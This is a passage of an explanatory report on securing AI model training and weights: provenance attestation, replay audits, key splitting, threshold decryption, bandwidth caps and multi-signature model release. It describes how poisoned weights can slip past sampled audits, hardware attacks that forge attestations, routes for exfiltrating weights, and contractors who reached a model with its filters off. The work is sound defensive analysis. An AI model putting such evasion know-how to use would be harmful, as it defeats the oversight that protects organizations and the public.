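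An administrator can't change the weights in the protected memory without installing altered training software, and doing that changes the measurements.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a prototype of such a system, built at Intel Labs, that covers everything from data preparation to deployment. Before a stage uses a file, a verification service checks that the expected party signed the file's record, that the digest matches and that the earlier steps ran as expected. Each new record includes the digests of its inputs' records, so a verifier can trace the finished model back to the raw data. An append-only log stores the records, making them hard to remove or replace later.

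Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller tested Atlas by fine-tuning two kinds of language model, BERT and a "reranker" that sorts search results. Training took less than 8% longer. *Building Trust in AI* gives a range of 6–8%, which includes producing and checking the records, signing, updating the log and the hardware attestation. It also cites separate research that found an overhead of under 10% for Llama 2, a larger language model, inside Intel's protected environments.

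We can probably infer little from these figures about a job on 64 graphics processors. Spoczynski and colleagues call their performance tests preliminary. Their prototype gets its attestations from Intel's central processors, and they describe attestation of graphics processors as a remaining challenge. They also leave the coordination of many protected environments in one training job to future work. They add that traditional supercomputer schedulers often lack the monitoring such a system needs.

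The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with AI risks, and the security company Mithril used a different method to cover graphics processors. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes their system, AICert, which relies on a *trusted platform module* (TPM), a security component found in most servers. The TPM records digests of the firmware and important system files as the machine starts, and later ties the training inputs to the finished weights. It can show what software the machine loaded, but it doesn't shield the machine's memory while a job runs.

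AICert was a proof of concept. It supported only fine-tuning, public data and machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and no outsider had audited it. The cloud provider supplies the virtual TPM it used, so the customer has to trust the provider. A verifier could confirm which data a job used, but not whether that data was poisoned, a problem Aguirre and Millet acknowledge the project had not addressed. Their claim that a verifier could confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors is therefore too strong.

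Military interest in this kind of record predates AICert. In November 2023, the US Army asked industry for information about an "AI bill of materials" for its Project Linchpin. Such a document lists a model's origins and components.

Hardware attestation can also miss tampering that happens after a training job starts. The top level of SLSA's *Build Environment track*, a working draft, would require hardware evidence that a build started in the expected environment. Checking the software's integrity while it runs is only a possible future level. If an attacker uses a flaw in the approved training program to take it over on the second day, the measurements from the first day still look correct.

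### When the suspect can open the server

SLSA's draft and Spoczynski and colleagues both exclude physical attacks on the hardware. This matters because someone who can open the server can reach the connection between the processor and main memory, although the processor encrypts what it stores there.

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three such attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, they placed a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module to observe or redirect the encrypted traffic. The equipment cost about $50 to $1,000. With WireTap and TEE.fail, the researchers extracted keys that genuine processors use to sign attestations. Anyone with such a key can forge an attestation for a machine that never ran the approved code. TEE.fail worked against the Intel technology that Atlas uses, and the researchers showed that it also undermined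 attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop attackers with physical access to the machine.

How much this weakens attestation depends on who the attacker is. If the air force is worried about an engineer who works remotely or someone using a stolen administrator account, attestation still helps, because neither can insert a board into a server. The air force now has to trust the people with keys to the server room, but it can apply a two-person rule there too, with locks, cameras and seals.

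If the air force hires a contractor to train the model and the contractor is the suspect, attestation is much weaker, because the contractor owns the servers and can open them in private. It doesn't need to attack the machine that trains the model, since a key from any vulnerable processor of the right type could sign a convincing attestation. The air force can reduce this risk by accepting attestations only from particular processors that its own staff have registered and sealed. Otherwise it needs evidence that doesn't depend on the contractor's hardware.

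### Replaying parts of the run

An auditor can repeat the training computation on other machines to get evidence that the finished weights came from approved inputs. Repeating all of it would double the computation, so most proposals have the auditor check a random sample. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a version for a customer who pays an untrusted provider to fine-tune a model.

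1. The customer and the provider fix the data, the starting model and the settings, and both record the digests.
2. The provider trains in deterministic mode and commits to a digest of every step. It regularly saves a checkpoint with everything needed to resume: the weights, the optimizer's internal values, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data.
3. After the last step, the provider seals the whole record, so that any later change is detectable.
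4. Only then does the auditor choose steps at random. If the provider knew the choice earlier, it could run just those steps honestly.
5. For each chosen step, the auditor loads the last checkpoint before it, repeats the training up to that step and compares the result with the sealed record, bit for bit.

Xia and colleagues require exact agreement because an attacker can exploit any tolerance by making many small changes, each within the permitted error.

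Suppose the winter retraining consists of 1,000 segments, each a little over four minutes long, and an auditor replays 50 of them. If the contractor altered *k* segments, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − C(1000 − k, 50) / C(1000, 50),

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. With one altered segment, this comes to 50/1,000, or 5%. With ten, it is about 40%, and with 57 it reaches 95%.

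The 5% case matters most because a model swap needs only one altered segment. Suppose the contractor replaces the weights between checkpoints 600 and 601. The remaining 399 segments start from the poisoned weights, but the contractor computes them honestly, so they replay correctly. Only segment 601 gives a mismatch, and the auditor has a 95% chance of not choosing it.

The auditor can improve the odds of catching tampering by looking for suspicious segments first. With all the checkpoints, software can measure how far the weights moved in each segment without retraining, and a crude swap would show up as a huge jump. The contractor could hide the jump by moving toward the poisoned weights gradually, but that means altering many segments, which random checks are good at catching. A swap is hardest to detect when the poisoned model is so close to the properly trained one that a single jump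 looks normal.

Xia and colleagues tested this kind of targeting by ranking steps according to how unusual the reported training error and weight changes were. When they secretly quadrupled the size of the adjustments in some steps, 9 of the 15 altered steps were among the most unusual 15%. When they skipped the weight update instead, only 1 of 15 was. In one comparison, targeting cut audit time by 49% and 67% for two versions of the cheating with enlarged adjustments but raised it by 38% for skipped updates. They set the sample sizes using knowledge of which steps they had altered, which a real auditor wouldn't have. A mix of targeted and random checks therefore seems safest.

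In a small demonstration with a 7-billion-parameter model, the auditor caught a false report at the eighth of ten randomly chosen steps. The provider had reported no change in the weights, but the replay showed that they had changed. The training took about six minutes and the audit took almost two and a half, because checking one step can require repeating several earlier ones.

Deterministic training is slower whether or not anyone audits it. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Xia and colleagues measured a 13.4% to 49.9% increase in training time, depending on the length of the training texts. The winter retraining would therefore need between 5,225 and 6,907 GPU-hours instead of 4,608, and most of that range is above the manifest's limit of 5,500. The replay would add about 5%. The auditor must also use the same type of processor and the same software as the provider. Under those conditions,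 all 2,100 steps that they replayed in a separate test, on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, matched exactly.

Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn removed the need for matching hardware. They trained OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, so that anyone can repeat any step on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same bits, even though the original run used 48 graphics processors. Their software adds numbers in the same order on every machine and computes each random number from the seed and the number's position. The order of the training data doesn't depend on the number of machines. They published the data and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and they hope many volunteers will each check a few steps and together cover the whole run.

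This made training take about five times as many GPU-hours as with well-optimized standard software. The winter retraining would take some 23,000 GPU-hours, or 15 days instead of three. This overhead may shrink soon. *CertiSum* and *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, both from November 2026, also aim for identical results when engineers divide a job among machines in different ways, and Nvidia published a guide to bitwise-deterministic pretraining this year.

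Replay has practical drawbacks too. Storing 1,000 checkpoints of 10 gigabytes each takes as much space as the entire winter dataset. The auditor has to see the data and the checkpoints, which is awkward if the video is classified or the contractor wants to protect trade secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove that a computation is correct without revealing its inputs, could avoid this, but generating them takes a lot of computation. The auditor's machines also need different administrators and preferably different management software. SLSA warns that if several rebuilders run the same vulnerable software, one attack can compromise them all.

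The auditor can replay short jobs in full instead of sampling segments. A fine-tuning job that normally takes four GPU-hours would take about 20 if it needed five times the compute, as OPEN-1B did, and a complete replay would take about 20 more. The replay would be certain to catch any altered segment, and most organizations could spare that much compute for a release. Complete replays of these short, late jobs may be the best use of the method, since so little poisoned data can corrupt a model during fine-tuning.

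### Accurate records of bad training

Suppose version 8 of the winter dataset contains 250 poisoned clips that two honest officers missed. The training service will sign a correct record, the hardware will attest that the approved program read the approved data, and a replay will reproduce the backdoor bit for bit. Valid provenance shows only that the weights came from approved inputs through an approved process, so a model that has it can still behave badly. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude from their scope harmful data that the customer has committed to. Donaghy and colleagues write that an audit doesn't remove a model's biases, although the auditor learns exactly what data they could have come from.

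The provenance records become useful again when someone discovers the problem. If Dana learns in March that a contractor's clips were poisoned, she can search the records for every model that used them, including models that started from the winter weights. The air force can withdraw those models and leave the rest in service. Without the records, it would have to suspect every model it had trained since the clips arrived.

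Evidence about behavior has to come from testing, and the same methods can protect the test results. Chaudhuri and colleagues were considering running evaluations inside trusted execution environments and publishing the scores as in-toto attestations. Each score would include the digest of the exact weights tested, so nobody could test a clean model and then release a different one under its results.

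## Encrypting weights so that no one person can unlock them

Provenance records show where a weights file came from, but anyone who can read the file can still copy it. An insider could take the winter weights to a machine outside the air force's control and fine-tune a backdoor into them, or sell them. Encryption makes the file useless without a key, so if using the key requires two people, no one can read the weights alone.

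### One short key for terabytes of weights

Anthropic described its model weights as "multi-terabyte" in its February 2026 risk report. Splitting a file that large among several officers would be clumsy, so organizations use *envelope encryption*, in which one short key encrypts the weights and a second key encrypts the first.

1. Software generates a random *data key* of 256 bits, or 32 bytes, and encrypts the weights with it.
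2. It encrypts the data key with a *wrapping key* and stores the result next to the encrypted weights.
3. It deletes the plain data key.
4. To read the weights later, somebody has to recover the data key with the wrapping key. Only this step needs a quorum.

Each checkpoint should have its own data key, so that unlocking the winter model doesn't also unlock last year's. When an approver leaves, the air force can replace the wrapping key and re-encrypt only the data keys, a few dozen bytes per checkpoint, rather than terabytes of weights. This doesn't stop someone who has kept a data key from decrypting existing copies of those weights. The air force can re-encrypt its own copies under a new data key, but not copies that have already been taken.

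### Splitting the key into shares

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard way to split a key. For a 2-of-3 quorum, it works because two points determine a straight line and one point does not. The arithmetic is *modulo* a prime number, so only the remainder after dividing by that prime is kept.

Suppose the wrapping key is the number 7 and the prime is 17. Software picks a random slope, in this case 3, and uses the line

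f(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 17).

Chloe receives f(1) = 10, Dana receives f(2) = 13 and Emil receives f(3) = 16. The software then deletes the line. The key is the line's value at x = 0, which nobody holds.

When Chloe and Emil combine their shares, they can work out the slope and follow the line back to zero:

slope = (16 − 10) / (3 − 1) = 3

key = 10 − 3 × 1 = 7

On her own, Chloe knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. If the key were 0, the slope would be 10. If the key were 5, the slope would be 5, and if it were 12, the slope would be 15, since 12 + 15 = 27, which leaves a remainder of 10. Exactly one slope fits each of the 17 possible keys. Because the software chose the slope at random, all 17 keys remain equally likely, and Chloe knows no more about the key than a stranger does. More computing power wouldn't help her. If the scheme used ordinary whole numbers and a positive slope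 instead of remainders, she could tell that the key was below 10.

A real system uses a prime larger than any 256-bit number, and each share is about as long as the key. A 3-of-5 quorum uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

Shamir's basic scheme doesn't detect a false share. If Emil submits 15 instead of 16, he and Chloe calculate a key of 16, which doesn't unlock anything, and neither can prove who was at fault. *Verifiable* secret sharing adds information that lets the holders check each share. The computer that splits the key is a greater risk because it holds the whole key. Organizations protect that step with a formal key ceremony.

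### Rebuilding the key or never assembling it

The simplest way to use the shares is to bring two of them to one computer and rebuild the wrapping key. While the whole key is on that computer, malware or an administrator there can copy it and from then on open every checkpoint without anyone else's approval.

*Threshold decryption* avoids this. In a threshold scheme, several parties carry out an operation such as decryption together while the secret key stays split among them (NIST, 2025). A small example can reuse the shares above with powers of 8 modulo 103, which repeat every 17 steps.

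The private wrapping key is still 7, and the matching public key is 8^7 = 72. Suppose the data key is 5. To wrap it, software picks a random number, say 2, and calculates 8^2 = 64 and 72^2 = 34. It uses 34 as a mask, stores 64 and 5 × 34 = 67, and discards the rest. Recovering the data key requires finding the mask, which equals 64^7.

1. Chloe's device raises 64 to the power of her share: 64^10 = 100.
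2. Emil's device does the same with his: 64^16 = 66.
3. The machine that needs the data key combines the two results. Chloe's and Emil's shares give the key through the formula 7 = 10 × 10 + 8 × 16 (mod 17), so the machine uses the same multipliers, 10 and 8, as powers: 100^10 × 66^8 = 34.
4. The machine divides 67 by 34 and gets the data key, 5.

No machine calculated the number 7 during the unlocking, and the shares never left the devices. With numbers this small, anyone could work back from 100 to Chloe's share by trying all 17 possibilities. Ordinary computers can't feasibly do this with full-size numbers, although a large quantum computer could.

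The data key still ends up on the requesting machine. Threshold decryption therefore limits a theft from that machine to one checkpoint, whereas a stolen wrapping key would open them all. The devices could also decrypt the weights jointly, so that even the data key stayed split. But AES, the usual cipher for large files, works on 16-byte blocks, so the devices would have to jointly decrypt 125 billion blocks for 2 terabytes of weights. The readable weights would still end up on the requesting machine.

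NIST is still collecting designs in this area. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited teams to submit them in January 2026. By mid-October, NIST had gathered 60 preview papers in three rounds, many of them about signatures. Two teams in the first round proposed threshold versions of AES. Only two entries, both in the third round, proposed threshold versions of NIST's own public-key encryption methods, which would suit a wrapping key. Full submissions need a specification, open-source code and test results, and NIST was waiting until after the third round to confirm the deadlines. Public analysis of the submissions will then support a report that may recommend further steps, according to Brandão and Peralta. An air force that needs a certified product in 2026 will therefore probably rebuild its key inside protected hardware.

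### Hardware that guards the key

A *hardware security module* (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them without revealing them. With k-of-n activation, each officer has a smart card that carries a share of a secret. In a two-of-three setup, when two officers insert their cards, the module rebuilds the secret internally and can then unwrap data keys. The server's administrator never sees the wrapping key, but everyone has to trust the module's manufacturer and its firmware.

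Activating the module can easily grant too much access. If two officers activate it on Monday and leave it active until Friday, any program with permission to use it can unwrap any checkpoint's data key during that time without further approval. In a stricter arrangement, two officers sign a separate request for each checkpoint, and the module unwraps only that checkpoint's data key.

The module must also check where it is sending the data key. With key release to attested hardware, the destination machine first uses a trusted execution environment to prove which software it is running. If the software matches the approved version, the module encrypts the data key so that only that environment can read it. Neither the approvers nor the machine's administrator can see the key. The 2025 attacks on such hardware are more serious here than for provenance, because the air force can discard a false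 training record once it discovers the forgery, but it can't take back a data key sent to a fake machine.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI laboratories, calls for AI chips that store keys where the host computer can't reach them and decrypt data only inside the chip. Current products fall short; on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on a protected environment in the central processor. The draft urges organizations to involve chip makers early because such features take years to develop.

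In February 2026, Anthropic's *Previous goals* listed candidates for an ambitious security project, including a study of whether protected hardware could cover all of the company's model research and development. Anthropic chose two other projects.

### After the weights are unlocked

Encryption protects stored weights, but a processor needs them decrypted to train or run the model, which is why Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection for the chips' computing cores. The quorum therefore controls when someone may unlock the weights, but not who copies them from memory afterwards or what people do with the running model.

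Suppose Chloe and Emil unlock the winter weights for a two-day evaluation. Unless the hardware prevents it, an administrator with full control of the evaluation machine can copy the weights from memory an hour later, and the copy will still work after the two days end. Anyone allowed to send video to the model can also use it for those two days without another approval.

If a model runs on 500 servers and several restart every night, it is impractical to have two officers approve each restart. The approvers would instead sign a standing rule, for example that servers running certain approved software may receive the data key until the end of the month, and the key service would apply it automatically. This is workable, but the approvers have to examine that software as carefully as the request, because any flaw in it could expose the weights for a month.

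An incident in April 2026 shows that people can misuse a model without obtaining its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an access key to Anthropic's systems. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, for roughly two weeks. Nobody took the weights. Even a perfect quorum on decryption would not have prevented the access, because the servers had already decrypted the model for legitimate use.

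In *Consensus Learning with Multi-Party Perturbation Triggers for Secure Model Access*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to extend joint control to the use of a model. Several parties together create a *trigger*, a pattern of small changes to the input data that carries features of each party's identity. The model works properly only on inputs with this joint trigger. In tests on four image datasets, accuracy with the trigger stayed within 2% of an unprotected model's. On unauthorized inputs, accuracy fell below 10%, which is no better than guessing when there are ten possible answers, as with handwritten digits.

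The method gives a different kind of assurance from encryption. Specialists have spent more than 25 years trying to break AES, and a thief with an encrypted file but no key can't read the weights. If only a trigger protects the model, the thief can read the weights and could fine-tune them on new labeled images until they work without the trigger, or look for an input pattern that imitates it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the model resisted the inputs they tried, but that doesn't prove it would resist every such attempt. The trigger could still be a useful extra barrier for weights that are also encrypted in storage.

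### What Anthropic has deployed

In May 2025, Anthropic described a working two-party system for access to weights. An employee who needs access authenticates with a physical security key, explains why, and has a second person authorize the request when it is made. Permission expires automatically after a limited period. A thief who takes over one account is therefore less likely to reach the weights, and the security team has fewer access events to watch.

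Anthropic describes software that checks for the second approval and then grants access. This is easier to run than a split key but somewhat weaker, because whoever administers the software may be able to grant access alone. An administrator can't do that with a properly split key, because the missing share isn't on the server. Anthropic acknowledged that its controls had "exceptions and bypasses", which it planned to reduce.

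The system served a security standard called ASL-3, which excluded "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defined them as people who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request time-limited access, which includes every employee who can use the two-party system. The company requires these employees to get a second approval but doesn't claim that its defenses would stop one who was determined to steal a model. This seems realistic, because a researcher with a good reason to load the weights will get a colleague's approval, and the colleague can't see what the researcher intends to do next.

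In February 2026, Anthropic said that a second employee must still approve access to weights and other sensitive resources, though it withheld part of the description for safety reasons. It also said that people with privileged cloud accounts have to sign in again every hour, and that systems reject sensitive operations from outside approved networks even if the credentials are valid. Sophisticated insiders were still out of scope, and remained so in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's next report. The company's report listed ten controls and redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which, so outsiders can't tell how many exceptions the two-party rule has.

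Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reported that the company had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. Until this year, some accounts evidently had such access without needing a colleague's approval each time. Anthropic's 2023 proposal had ruled out this kind of access. The automated accounts are probably harder to remove, because the software that serves a model needs the weights at all hours.

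In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By 19 October, it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". These prototypes didn't focus on physical security. Another prototype checks whether a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights, which could reveal that someone had swapped the model on a running server. Anthropic aims to complete most of a broader list of security improvements by July 2027.

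### RAND's security levels and the SL5 Standard

Security specialists often compare AI companies' defenses on a five-level scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND. Each level describes the attackers that a company could probably stop.

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professionals looking for easy targets.
- SL3: cybercrime groups and insiders.
- SL4: routine operations by the most capable state hacking organizations.
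- SL5: those organizations' top-priority operations.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on a security newsletter, puts the leading AI companies at about SL3. This is an outside estimate, and it may be generous about insiders, since ASL-3 excludes sophisticated ones. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* said that no leading developer, including Anthropic, could yet withstand sophisticated insiders and states with new chains of attacks.

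The standard by Thiergart and colleagues sets out what SL5 might require. They work for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. The contributors they thank include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief. They assume an attacker with about 1,000 experts, up to $1 billion and several years. Version 0.1, from March 2026, is a partial draft that focuses on measures that take a long time to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips.

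Its central idea is the *weight enclave*, an isolated part of a network that already has no connection to the outside world. Every system that trains, runs or studies the model by reading its most sensitive weights has to be inside an enclave. Each enclave occupies one building and has no network link to other enclaves.

Several rules limit what an insider can do after the weights are unlocked. An enclave runs only software that has passed testing and carries a valid signature, and this rule also covers the small programs on the AI chips. The draft bans interactive coding, so a researcher can't open a session and type a command to copy the weights. AI models that write and run their own experiments do so in confined environments outside the enclave.

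Signing each program isn't enough if an attacker can run approved programs in a harmful order. For instance, one program might move numbers from protected memory into a temporary file, and another might write temporary files to a log that leaves the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest chips that accept operations only in an approved sequence, or larger programs that reviewers have checked as a whole. They say it is an open question whether either approach is feasible for ordinary AI work.

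The draft also applies NIST's dual-authorization control, AC-3(2), to AI. Organizations choose which actions need two people's approval, focusing on those that involve the protected models or their keys. For operations on weights, at least one of the two must be a custodian with the highest of five clearance levels. The organization may enforce the rule with a split key or with approval software like Anthropic's. The split key looks like the better choice against an attacker with $1 billion, since approval software gives the attacker one more server to break into.

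These rules would slow research on a model's internals, because researchers often try one thing after another and would have to submit each new program for testing and signing. Companies that train one model across several sites might have to carry data between buildings on encrypted disks, which Thiergart and colleagues say could make such training infeasible. They are unsure whether long-distance links can be made safe enough to avoid this.

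### Limiting how fast data can leave

Large weights take a long time to move, and defenders can take advantage of that. A limit on outbound bandwidth caps how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Suppose the cap is 10 megabits per second and a thief wants to send out 2 terabytes:

2 × 10^12 bytes × 8 = 1.6 × 10^13 bits

1.6 × 10^13 bits / 10^7 bits per second = 1.6 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 18.5 days

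On an unrestricted line of 10 gigabits per second, the same theft takes 27 minutes. The thief would also need the entire capped connection for those 18.5 days, which somebody should notice. If the thief used only a tenth of it to stay hidden, the theft would take about six months.

The model's normal output is tiny by comparison. At about four bytes per token, 10 megabits per second is enough for roughly 300,000 tokens every second. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving more capacity by removing the model's internal reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. They want hardware to enforce the cap so that it holds even if nobody detects the theft, but they haven't settled on a specific limit.

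Anthropic introduced a preliminary version of this control in May 2025 and said it was more specific to protecting weights than its other measures. The company hoped to lower the limits over time until a thief could hardly finish stealing the weights before being detected. During its hardening effort in 2026, Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

A thief can quantize the weights first, which might cut 2 terabytes to 500 gigabytes. The smaller file would take 4.6 days to copy through the capped connection, though the model would probably lose some quality. Encryption can also create a way around the cap. If an encrypted backup sits in ordinary storage outside the enclave, the thief can copy it at full speed and then needs only the 32-byte data key, which passes through the capped connection in 26 microseconds. Encrypted copies should therefore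 stay behind the same cap, or the data key should never be readable outside protected hardware.

Bandwidth limits do little for small models. The air force's winter weights take up 10 gigabytes, so sending them over a 10-megabit-per-second connection would take a little more than two hours. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their cap depends on the weights being much larger than the data that has to leave, and they call for other controls where that isn't true.

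The air force also has to send the winter weights to 400 drones, which must decrypt them with no officers present. Each drone therefore needs its own key, and an enemy who captures a drone may be able to extract the key or read the weights from memory. Quorum-controlled encryption protects the model at the training site and in storage, but the air force should assume that its enemies will eventually read any model it puts on a drone. It can still prevent them from loading an altered version onto the other 399 drones if those drones check signatures before loading anything.

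## Releasing models under several signatures

An organization can release weights by sending them to its own machines, as when the air force sends the winter weights to its 400 drones, or by publishing them for anyone to download. A quorum has much more control over the first kind of release, because a drone can check signatures every time it starts, so the air force can still withdraw a bad model a month later. The approvers can't recall weights once they are public.

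### Signing a model

A model is usually a folder of files. Several may hold the weights, while others hold settings or, for a language model, the table used to split text into tokens. If a publisher signed each file separately, someone could combine genuine weights from one version with genuine settings from another. The OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format avoids this by covering the whole folder. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

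1. Software computes a digest of every file and lists the digests in a manifest.
2. The publisher signs the manifest and stores the signature in a separate file, leaving the model's own files unchanged.
3. Before using the model, the recipient's software checks the signature, computes the digests again and compares them with the manifest.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) recommends this format. According to its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the training process should sign the model as early as possible, and the publisher should add another signed statement at publication, because an insider could tamper with the files in between. The recipient should check the signatures as late as possible, ideally just before loading the files into memory. The recipient also needs a policy on whose signatures to accept, since a stranger can produce a valid one. With these measures, the company that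 hosts the download can't alter a model unnoticed, though it can still withhold it.

Google (2025) notes that the method assumes nobody has compromised the training infrastructure, so approvers should check a model's provenance before they sign.

Several companies now sign models. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalog just before publishing it, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs its Granite models, although its *Granite trust, safety and security* still calls signing an experimental feature. Google's model-sharing site Kaggle tried a prototype that automatically signs each model under the uploader's identity, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). Automation matters because, as Chaudhuri and colleagues observed in 2024, developers had largely ignored an earlier signing option on Hugging Face, another sharing site, probably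 because managing the keys was too much work.

None of these signatures shows that a quorum agreed. Users of older Granite models check that the signer was the account granite.preview@ibm.com, so they can't tell whether one employee or five approved the release. To enforce a quorum, the recipient's software has to count approvers.

### Separate signatures

The simplest solution is for each approver to sign the same manifest with their own key. Because OMS keeps signatures outside the model, the air force can store one signature file per officer next to the weights and have the drones require two.

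The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for secure software updates, turns this into a complete system. It divides authority among four roles, each with its own keys and its own threshold. The air force might set them up like this:

- *Root*: any three of five senior officers sign the list of keys and thresholds for all the roles. They keep their keys offline.
- *Targets*: any two of four approvers sign the list of approved models, with each file's size and digest.
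- *Snapshot*: one key signs the current version numbers of the lists, so nobody can combine lists from different dates.
- *Timestamp*: a server automatically signs a short, frequently renewed statement of which snapshot is the latest.

The timestamp key has to be on a connected machine, where an intruder might steal it. The theft would do limited damage because that key can't approve a model.

Under TUF's rules, a device counts each key only once, even if its signature appears several times. The device can't check who holds a key, so the root officers have to make sure each key belongs to a different person.

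### One signature from several people

A *threshold signature* is a single signature that can be produced only when k key holders take part. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies one way to produce such a signature. FROST splits the signing key into Shamir shares and never reassembles it.

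The numbers from the encryption example also work here, though a real organization would use a separate key for signing. The private key is 7 and the public key is 8^7 = 72 (mod 103). Chloe's share is 10 and Emil's is 16, and their multipliers are 10 and 8. Slightly simplified, they sign a release like this:

1. Chloe and Emil each pick a secret random number, say 4 and 6. They send 8^4 = 79 and 8^6 = 9 to a coordinator, a program that organizes the signing. The product of these values is 93 (mod 103).
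2. The coordinator sends both officers the release statement and the two values. Their devices hash the statement together with 93 and the public key. Suppose the result is 3.
3. Chloe's device calculates 4 + 3 × 10 × 10 = 304, which is 15 (mod 17). Emil's calculates 6 + 3 × 8 × 16 = 390, which is 16.
4. The coordinator adds 15 and 16 to get 31, or 14 (mod 17). The signature is the pair (93, 14).

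A drone checks whether 8^14 equals 93 × 72^3 modulo 103, and both come to 34. The only key it needs is the public key, 72. Chloe and Dana could have produced a signature that passes the same test, so the check doesn't show which two officers signed.

In the real protocol, each signer uses two random numbers, which blocks a forgery attack on earlier schemes. Signers must never reuse these numbers, because reuse can expose their shares. Everyone who starts a FROST signing must also finish it. If Emil's device sends a bad value or stops responding, the coordinator has to start again, perhaps with Dana.

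### Accountability or simplicity

The main attraction of FROST is that it can produce signatures accepted by standard software for Ed25519, a common signature method. A drone that can check only one signature from one key could therefore enforce a quorum without any change to its software.

The drawback is that nobody can tell from the signature who approved a bad model. Boneh and Komlo, in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, compare this with a bank that requires three of five executives to authorize a transfer. If the transfer turns out to be fraudulent, the bank will want to know which three approved it. Separate signatures show who signed. Their total size and checking time grow with the number of signers, but this hardly matters for model releases. Two Ed25519 signatures take up 128 bytes instead of 64, next to 10 gigabytes of weights.

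A better argument for hiding the signers is that an enemy who captures a drone could learn from its software how many approvals a release needs and which keys count, and therefore how many officers to blackmail or hack. Boneh and Komlo propose a compromise in which the signature hides the threshold and the signers from the public, but anyone with a secret tracing key can identify who signed. They give reasonably efficient versions for small groups.

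Threshold schemes can also make it easier to replace lost or exposed shares. *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures*, by Boneh, Partap and Rotem, presents schemes in which signers can renew their shares without changing the public key, and each signature still identifies who signed.

Separate signatures look like the better choice for the air force because they use well-tested tools and let an inquiry establish who approved what. The keys stored on a drone don't need to carry officers' names. FROST makes more sense for older devices whose startup software can't be changed.

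### One update, from approval to withdrawal

Suppose the drones run release 11 and the winter weights are to become release 12.

1. *Approval.* Dana and Emil review the test results. Each signs a statement with the manifest's digest, the release number, the type of drone, and an expiry date.
2. *Transfer.* The files travel by network, radio or memory stick. The people and machines along the way don't have to be trustworthy, because the drone will detect any change.
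3. *Check.* The *loader*, the program that reads weights into the drone's memory, verifies that two different officers signed, that the approval is still valid and that it covers this type of drone. It then computes the files' digests, which takes about ten seconds at one gigabyte per second.
4. *Version check.* The drone records the highest release it has activated in a hardware counter that can only go up. The counter is at 11, so the loader accepts release 12. It would refuse release 10, even though that release has two genuine signatures.
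5. *Activation.* While the drone is on the ground, the loader tries the new model on stored test images. If the results are as expected, the drone switches to release 12 and raises the counter. Raising the counter before this test could leave the drone with a broken new model and an old one it is no longer allowed to load.
6. *Withdrawal.* In March, testers find a flaw. Two officers sign a new list of approved models without release 12. Once a drone has the new list, its loader refuses that release.

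After the withdrawal, the air force may want last year's weights back, but the counter blocks release 11. The officers can approve the same files again as release 13, which requires two new signatures.

TUF covers much of this process but leaves installation to each organization. It requires devices to store the latest trusted lists and refuse older ones. An attacker who can rewrite a drone's storage could still restore an older list. Keeping the latest version number in a hardware counter would make this more difficult, because the counter is harder to set back than ordinary storage.

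The counter creates the risk of a fast-forward attack, in which someone raises the version number so far that genuine updates look outdated (The Update Framework, *Security*). The Update Framework can recover by replacing keys and deleting some of the stored lists, but a counter that only goes up can't. As a simple precaution, the loader can reject any release number more than, say, 100 above the current one.

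### When the loader or its keys fail

A technician who can install a different loader can bypass the signature check, and so can anyone who can replace the public keys stored on the drone. The usual defense is *secure boot*, in which permanent code in the processor checks the signature on the startup software, which in turn checks the loader. Changes to the loader and its keys also need a quorum. The loader needs its own version counter too, or an attacker could reinstall an old signed loader with a known flaw.

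Keys have to be replaced when they expire or when the officers who hold them leave. Under TUF, a new root list needs enough signatures from both the old root keys and the new ones. Suppose a drone has been in a warehouse for two years and has only root list 3. It downloads lists 4, 5 and 6 in order and checks each against the one before. Only list 6 has to be unexpired.

This fails if three of the five root officers lose their keys at once, because the other two can't approve replacements. It also fails if an attacker steals three keys, since the attacker can then appoint new approvers. In either case, air force technicians would probably have to update all 400 drones by hand. TUF's specification warns that safe recovery from a theft on that scale is nearly impossible.

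### Devices that miss a withdrawal

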